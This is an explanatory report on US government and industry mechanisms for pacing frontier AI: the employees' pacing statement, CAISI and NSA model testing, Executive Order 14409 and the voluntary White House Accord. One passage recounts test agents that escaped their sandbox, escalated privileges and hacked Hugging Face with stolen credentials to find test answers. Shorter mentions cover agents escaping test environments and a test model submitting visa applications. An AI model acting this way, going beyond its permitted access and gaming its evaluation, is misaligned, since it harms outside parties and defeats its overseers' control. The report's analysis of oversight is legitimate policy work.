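# US government-led mechanisms for pacing frontier AI, and the part of rival labs and open-source developers

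## What is the US government being asked to build, and why?

Pacing frontier AI means deliberately limiting how soon developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. The extreme case is a pause. An early public demand for one came in 2023, when Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to frontier development, according to Gizmodo. A different request reached the US government in the summer of 2026, from employees of the leading AI companies. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a seven-sentence statement.

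The signatories share a belief common in their companies that they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building better ones. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore want more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But no company or country wants to slow down alone while its competitors continue, and the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist. The signatories' only request is that the US government support an international project to create the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not specify a tool, threshold, agency or date.

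### Who signed and who endorsed it

The list of signatures grew quickly. The copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on the day of publication had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Two days later, Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported 1,293, and the blogger Simon Willison later found 1,324.

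Anthropic employees supplied 533 of the first 1,134 signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The remaining 18 came from other employers, including Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and Thinking Machines, a start-up whose chief scientist, John Schulman, heads the list. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI, Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Groups devoted to open models were also barely represented, though the copy of the list includes a researcher from one of them, EleutherAI.

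The signatories are a modest share of the labs' staff. Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the signatures by the staff numbers on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. The last figure is especially rough, because the Google signatures include people from Google Cloud. The list is unusual for the seniority of its signatories. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the effort.

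OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. Anthropic tied its support to its research from the previous month on AI systems that speed up AI development. OpenAI wrote that acceleration might someday become so high that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, "alongside other labs and the open-source community". This went beyond the employees' statement, which had asked the government only to support an international effort and had not mentioned open-source developers. OpenAI counted those developers as partners, although many of them build the kind of model that is hardest to hold back.

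Meta's position was less settled. The day its chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that talk from rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean abandoning American values, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### The basic concepts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change. In early December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* applied the label to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers, or labs for short.

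Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and modify the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. The open-source community consists of the developers, hosting platforms, foundations and users who build, share and adapt openly released models and software. Open weights complicate any plan for pacing because a developer cannot recall them once other people have copies.

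Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure the total for a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. A limit on training runs alone would not cover inference, so a company could instead use its chips to run thousands of AI systems as researchers.

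Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. A developer can use it to keep up with frontier models without repeating all the work that went into them. Willison reports that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, and some of it already happens. At Anthropic, Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns from vast amounts of data. In a comment that akrolsmir copied along with the signatures, he wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that its agents, which are models that act by themselves over many steps, produced more than three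 days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. Both companies were reporting on themselves, and a day of "research output" may not amount to a day of progress.

The larger worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models designs and trains the next one faster than people could. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026) argues that human organisations have so far slowed development unintentionally, because researchers need rest, engineers have to talk to each other and experiments wait for a place in the schedule. Automation would remove much of this delay.

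### Building the means, deciding to slow down, and stopping

Public debate soon conflated three proposals that call for different decisions. The first is to build the means to slow down, which would involve finding ways to measure progress, check what developers are doing and agree on limits. The second is to use those means to slow down, and the third is to halt frontier development outright. The signatories jointly asked only for the means to slow down. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, misreported this as a request for a slowdown, though the article itself described it correctly.

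Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in her comment that deliberate pacing is heavy-handed and that society may never need it. She wanted people to research and test the tools before a crisis because she thought a badly designed version could do more harm than good. Danny Sawyer of Google signed for much the same reason, but expects any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of pacing, but it is unclear from them how many would use it today.

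The distinction is sound, but it should reassure opponents less than the signatories suggest. Once the tools exist, a slowdown becomes easier and therefore more likely, so anyone who opposes a slowdown has a reason to oppose the tools. Some of those behind the request also soon went further. By early September Pachocki was calling for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules, and Amodei published an essay that month titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". OpenAI promised to argue for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", and to work on standards with other labs whether or not the government helped.

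It is still unclear exactly what pacing would slow. Lauren Deason, a machine learning engineer at Meta, signed but asked for much more clarity about what the ability to pace would mean. One candidate measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time around the start of December, and thezvi reports that the company suggested it as an aid to pacing.

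### Why the signatories think no company can slow down alone

Suppose one lab delays its next model by six months to study a safety problem. Its rivals keep going and win over some of its customers and researchers. The most capable model in the world still arrives at about the same date, perhaps from a less careful developer, so the delay has hurt the lab and done very little for safety. Every lab faces the same choice, so all of them may keep racing even if each would prefer that everyone slowed down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

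A government could change the choice by applying the same rule to every lab at once and checking that each complies. Experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said that the labs want such a neutral referee. Competition law is another reason to involve the state, because rivals who agree among themselves to hold back their products may be breaking it. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI both mention antitrust rules as an obstacle.

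Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop." He has a point, because the signatories include people who set the pace. A lab can stop for a while, as OpenAI did that month when, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, a security breach forced it to pause model training. The argument from competition applies to a slowdown long enough for a lab to lose its position. Even then, a company could promise to slow down if its rivals did the same, and it would give up little until they agreed. Schulman asked for something close to this in his comment. He would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

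The breach Altman was talking about was the immediate background to the statement. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which draws on OpenAI's account. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a piece of network software inside the test environment. They then gained enough privileges to reach a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. They got into Hugging Face's production systems using stolen credentials and further exploits. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion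 days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Axios names a second victim, Modal Labs.

Proposals for pacing predate the July breach. In June, Anthropic called for the option of a pause, and Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as The Decoder reported at the time. In the breach, a leading developer lost control of its agents during a test and found out only because of outside events. This is strong evidence that containment and oversight need to improve, but only indirect evidence about whether automated research will accelerate out of control, which is the danger the signatories describe.

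### Objections and replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, called the statement progress but thought it far too soft. thezvi reproduces his criticism. Soares says that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it at once. He objects to the phrase "emerging risks" because a reader can take it to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while a signatory may mean the replacement of humanity. He also doubts that security measures and oversight would help much once recursive self-improvement is well under way. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

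thezvi, who endorses the statement, concedes most of this and defends the wording anyway. The word "stop" would have cost many signatures, and the vagueness was deliberate, so that people with different views of the danger could agree on the next step. In his view security and oversight are necessary even if they turn out not to be enough. This seems right as an account of how to get 1,300 employees of rival firms to sign one page. The price is that a legislator cannot learn from the page how bad its signatories think things are. Their individual comments are much blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

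Others fear the mechanism more than the risks it is meant to reduce. A body able to slow AI everywhere would hold great power, and some critics called the proposal a step towards international tyranny. Several signatories share part of this worry. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many plans for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis is sure to be a bad one. He signed so that people would start early on a better design. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes that the tools will not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Brandon Houghton warns that rules for public models alone could drive the most advanced systems into private use by a select few. Nobody has yet written down a design, so the fears and the reassurances are equally hard to test for now.

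Some also suspect that large firms want rules because rules would protect them. Huxiu notes that regulation raises the cost of entering frontier development and so helps the leaders keep their place, though it accepts that the signatories have seen capabilities grow faster than people can check and repair. The Next Web calls self-interest "a charge, not a proven motive". The suspicion grew because the statement appeared within days of an open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had championed open-weight models. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the companies they cover. Whether a rule would protect large firms depends largely on its form. A ceiling on the most capable systems would restrict the signatories' own employers first, whereas a costly licence for everyone would burden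 small developers and open projects most.

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signatories answer that the effort has to be international. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His colleague Dylan Moore wants the United States to keep its lead and not to slow down while competitors advance. The administration the signatories were addressing had argued that international governance of AI would put the country at a disadvantage against China. The signatories present the new tools as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which thezvi reads as a pitch to the White House to extend something it was already doing.

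## How does the US government examine frontier models today?

The "work already underway" that the signatories wanted to extend happens through two channels, both voluntary for labs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has agreements with individual companies. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Defense Department, has led a separate process for models that are unusually good at hacking.

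The government also used to require companies developing powerful models to report to it, under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. CAISI's testing agreements, which were always voluntary, remained in place.

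### CAISI's agreements with the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The companies promised the government access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

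Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, bringing the number of companies to five. Meta was not among them. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers often hand over versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions because a finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and refusals alone don't show what the model is able to do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts, gives CAISI regular feedback.

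By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. The number is hard to interpret, since a quick check of one skill and a month of testing could each count as one evaluation. Still, the evaluations show that the testing process works and that companies sometimes use it well before a launch.

These examinations give the government information. If CAISI's testers find that a model can help an amateur break into a power station, they can tell the company and their colleagues in other agencies. Under the agreements, though, the company chooses whether to improve its product.

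CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

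By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI staff were already reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't detect a softened finding while CAISI publishes nothing.

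### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Officials who had promised to leave AI alone began to worry about models that could attack banks, hospitals and the government's own networks. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Most of the order concerns cyber defence, but Section 3 deals with frontier models.

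That section gave three officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The officials are the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several others, including the director of NIST. The text does not mention CAISI.

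A model that reaches a certain level on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA determines which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The category is much narrower than "frontier model" because only cyber capabilities count. A model that excelled at automating AI research but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

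Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected outside organisations. That release comes before the public one, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch.

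Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model early so they can find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool. The developer and the government choose them together. Trump's order gives no criteria for choosing them, according to the law-firm analysis in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration. A company left off the list would lose time to a competitor on it, and without criteria it could hardly show that the decision was unfair.

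The section closes with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Preclearance means getting approval before acting. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement this way in any case, because he invoked no statute that would support it, and that the courts would have stopped him. Trump therefore conceded little by including the disclaimer. It also applies only to Section 3 and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public use.

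An earlier version of the order, which Trump had planned to sign on 21 May, would have given the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. He cancelled the ceremony because he feared the order would weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory and says the government would have had formal authority to evaluate models. AI companies objected that this would slow them down while Chinese firms faced nothing similar. Tom's Hardware attributes the mandatory review to an early, unsigned draft, and Mondaq mentions only the longer window. The cut from 90 days to 30 is well attested, but it is less certain that the version Trump dropped in May would have made the review mandatory.

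### The unpublished framework and its users

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had met their 1 August deadline, and said that a meeting with companies would follow (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmark and its thresholds are classified. The White House also declined to publish the framework, although it is unclassified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

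Even the companies may have known little beforehand. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but sources told the news site Semafor that these three and Meta had still not seen details on the day of the meeting. Both accounts could be true if the agencies changed the draft after the companies saw it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also raises a practical problem for companies outside the briefing, which would have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read.

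The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It is difficult to know who has taken part because neither the companies nor the administration has to release results or even disclose that a review took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains. OpenAI is an exception. Altman said in early September that it had submitted its new model, Astra, for review, and he called the process "productive", but he did not disclose whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model.

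OpenAI had also gone through a less formal version in June, before the framework existed. It showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. They asked the company to release first to a small group of partners, and OpenAI gave them the partners' names. Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch on 26 June. The administration agreed to a broad launch around 8 July. OpenAI complied with the request but did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

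Some observers conclude that the scheme is not voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose access to its market and could guess what might happen if it refused. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the political right. The timing supports this view but doesn't prove why OpenAI agreed. The process was also less orderly than "licensing" suggests. Applicants for a licence can usually read the conditions and appeal against a refusal, whereas OpenAI had a request from officials and no published standard against which to judge it.

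### One model from training to release

A hypothetical case shows where the government learns something and where it can only ask. Suppose a lab with a CAISI agreement trains a model from January to April, and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 July and to the public on 1 August.

From January to April, officials may not know that the model exists, because Trump's order does not oblige the lab to announce a training run. The lab may ask the government at this stage whether the model is likely to qualify as covered, but officials have to wait for the lab to ask.

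In April the lab's engineers start using the finished model. They might run thousands of copies to write code and design experiments for its successor. The government learns about this only if the lab tells it.

In May the lab sends CAISI a version without safeguards, which lets officials measure how much the model helps with a cyberattack and compare it with other labs' models. The lab also submits the model for the classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides that the model is covered. If CAISI's testers find a serious problem, they can ask the lab to fix it.

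The access period could begin on 1 June, 30 days before the partners receive the model. The lab could instead offer a week. During June, officials study the model and help choose the partners. If they want more time, they can ask the lab to postpone the 1 July release to partners. They can also ask it to postpone the public launch, as they did with GPT-5.6, but the order sets no minimum interval between the partner release and the public launch. CAISI can continue testing after 1 August, but if the weights are open, it will be too late to contain any flaw it finds then.

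The lab had already had the model for about two months when the access period opened. A lab that declined to use either channel could follow the same schedule without the government learning anything before the launch.

### Who checks the NSA?

The director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a particular model has reached it. Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticises this in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that if the threshold is badly chosen or a test is faulty, nobody outside has both the expertise and the standing to catch the mistake.

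Liu would bring in federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit institutes that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. She suggests candidates including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and a centre run by MITRE. The Defense Department would designate suitable centres to assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. She concedes that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers the burden manageable.

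The proposal would probably catch technical errors, and published criteria would make favouritism harder to hide. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the government. The centres would check the work of agencies that already employ them, and a centre whose findings embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract.

It would also tell the public little. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classification keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the secrecy may also leave developers unable to tell in advance whether a model will meet the threshold.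 A summary of how many models the government reviewed, and how long each review took, would answer part of Hickok's objection without revealing any tests.

### What this contributes to pacing

A rule that slowed development above a certain level of capability would need people outside the labs who could measure that level. CAISI and the NSA are getting practice at this. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, depends on such measurement. It argues that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they go beyond successive capability thresholds, and it favours basing those thresholds on perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. The NSA's benchmark also has a threshold, but crossing it leads only to an offer of early access and does not oblige the developer to show anything.

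The measurements are still immature. Many models now work as agents, and the government has no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the booking may record a success and miss a serious mistake that the agent made along the way. A thirty-day review may be too short to find such problems, and the Congressional Research Service lists its length among the scheme's possible gaps. The service also warns that attackers could target the sensitive model details that agencies accumulate.

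Testing before release can delay a launch, but it is a weak form of pacing. The request about GPT-5.6 delayed general access by about two weeks. A delay costs a lab some revenue, but its researchers can keep using the model and training the next one. If automated research is what makes progress dangerously fast, that research continues during the review.

Confidential tests also cannot reassure a lab that is considering a slowdown about what its rivals are doing, because only the government sees the results. After taking part in government testing, OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards. Officials who examine several labs' models could in principle tell each lab whether the others meet a common standard without revealing trade secrets, but the order does not provide for this.

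The largest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. Executive Order 14409 ties the access period to a planned release to partners, so the period never starts if a lab plans no such release. This matters because one of the models involved in the July breach did its damage before any release. CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models with the labs' agreement, but labs have the least reason to volunteer the models that give them the greatest advantage in research.

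After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and greater visibility into how companies use models internally. Visibility is the most useful of these for pacing, because incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Officials would need to know how much of a lab's research its models were already doing, and neither CAISI's agreements nor the June order requires a lab to tell them.

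## What have companies promised the White House?

CAISI and the NSA usually see a model only after a company has finished it and chosen to hand it over. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement with President Trump that also covers models still in training. Its name comes from an executive order of the same day, which told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

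### The text of the Accord

The signing on 29 September followed calls from some of the executives to slow frontier development. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but declined to sign. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with CAISI, while Meta, which signed the Accord, was absent from the testing agreements in May.

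Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models, meaning what they can do and whether they behave as their developers intend. It does this during both training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
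- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent organisation assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

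The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. They acknowledged that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and manufacturers have long used similar arrangements. The reasoning is that managers should not be the only people who judge whether their own controls work. A board committee matters because a company may profit greatly from releasing a model quickly, even when its testers have found unresolved risks. Directors who hear about those risks directly can overrule managers who want to go ahead.

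Suppose a model in training breaks out of its test environment and logs into another company's server. The monitoring should raise an alarm. The internal team would find out why the barriers failed and make sure engineers repaired them. The auditor would later test the alarm and the repairs, then report to the board committee, which could press for more changes. But the Accord does not require the company to stop the training run, delay the model's release or tell the government what happened.

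### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of checking compliance. National Law Review also notes that it lacks rules on an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods. The government does not choose or approve the auditors, so each company can hire and pay its own. The companies do not have to publish the audit results.

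Kumari's *US AI accord* also notes that there is no common testing method. Without one, two favorable reports could mean very different things. One auditor might spend months trying to make a model misbehave, while another might only confirm that the company had followed its own procedures. A rival or a member of the public who saw neither report could not tell which company had done more.

The Accord also sets no limit on the pace of development. A company could build its next model twice as fast as its last and keep every promise, provided that its controls worked. The duty to fix problems comes closest to a limit, since a long repair could delay a model, but the company would decide whether the problem was serious enough to justify waiting.

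The promise to monitor models in training goes further than Executive Order 14409, but the Accord does not settle whether a company "deploys" a finished model when it runs thousands of copies only internally, to do research. If that does not count as deployment, the controls could lapse at the stage that most worried the signatories of the July statement.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the best case for a voluntary promise. Because the companies made their commitments publicly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, might be able to punish any that break them. Companies can choose auditors with the right expertise without waiting for the government to license any. If something goes wrong, the audits could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

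This would give the Accord some force, but the FTC would find many of the promises hard to enforce. It could easily prove that a company had failed to hire an auditor, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust," because the word is so vague. The Cato Institute itself complains that the text leaves it unclear to companies when the government may intervene and what tools it may use.

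Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for much stricter rules. In a letter that ARI (2026) published, they argued that the government should set mandatory safety standards because technology companies could not be trusted to write their own. They wanted compulsory, independent audits and tests of models before both internal and public use. One of the groups, Encode AI, had helped to organise the employees' statement in July.

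### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

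The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It had no statutory authority or budget when Trump announced it, Stan reported. It therefore cannot order a company to do anything, but its leaders run agencies that have their own powers. Ferguson's FTC had already opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments.

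The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force must produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and Trump told it to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

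At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is the closest to pacing, since it could include what to do when developers cannot reliably control a model. According to a White House account, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules.

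Its leaders were blunter about incidents, warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or a "failure to take responsibility". The first case before them was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the Accord.

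The warning goes further than the Accord, which contains no promise to notify the government. But a lab that promptly reports an escaped agent would be informing a group whose leaders include the head of an agency already investigating such escapes. Labs that expect candid reports to bring them legal trouble may report as little as they can. Michael's system would work better with clear rules about which incidents count, how soon a company must report them and what the FTC may do with the information.

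### The December milestones

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when members of the Force met representatives of the six signatories. SpaceX attended for xAI. CNA and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA: gigantes de IA definem prazos* report the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process and timetable for introducing the controls | Have minimum internal standards in place |
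| Internal team | Form the team | No further milestone |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | No further milestone |
| Board committee | No milestone | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance with the Accord |

None of these deadlines had passed by early December. They make the Accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but they are much less useful for judging the quality of the work. Companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls are due, and there is no deadline for completing a first audit. The companies promised only to "aim" for a board committee meeting by the end of January.

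The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They also stressed that auditing internal controls requires standards, but set no deadline for writing them. Until those standards exist, auditors and their clients will have to decide between themselves what counts as an adequate test.

The meeting also covered recent discoveries by AI companies that could affect the encryption protecting computer systems. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government can therefore use meetings about the Accord to discuss new capabilities with several labs at once, although it did not need the Accord to do so.

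### Why the administration prefers self-policing

Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. He says nobody can slow its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* The Force's official purpose is to keep the United States in the lead in AI worldwide. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump has described his approach as corporate "self-policing".

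American opponents of regulation argue for this approach on the grounds that restrictions at home would give China the advantage. Another reason for it is that AI drives much of US investment and stock market growth. Companies also know more about their models than regulators do, and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date.

Some Republicans in Congress take a similar view. Representative Roger Williams of Texas told Reuters that he would start by letting the private sector compete and grow (*'I'm not a doomer'*, The Straits Times). His colleague Ralph Norman accepted that voters want guardrails but thought working them out would take a lot of time.

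The argument from expertise is strong on how to test a model but weaker on the pace of development. Self-policing relies on each company having its own reasons to be careful, but the July signatories argued that competition stops companies from acting on those reasons. The argument about China counts only against the United States slowing down alone, which the signatories did not ask for. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have already discussed AI and agreed that it needs safety measures.

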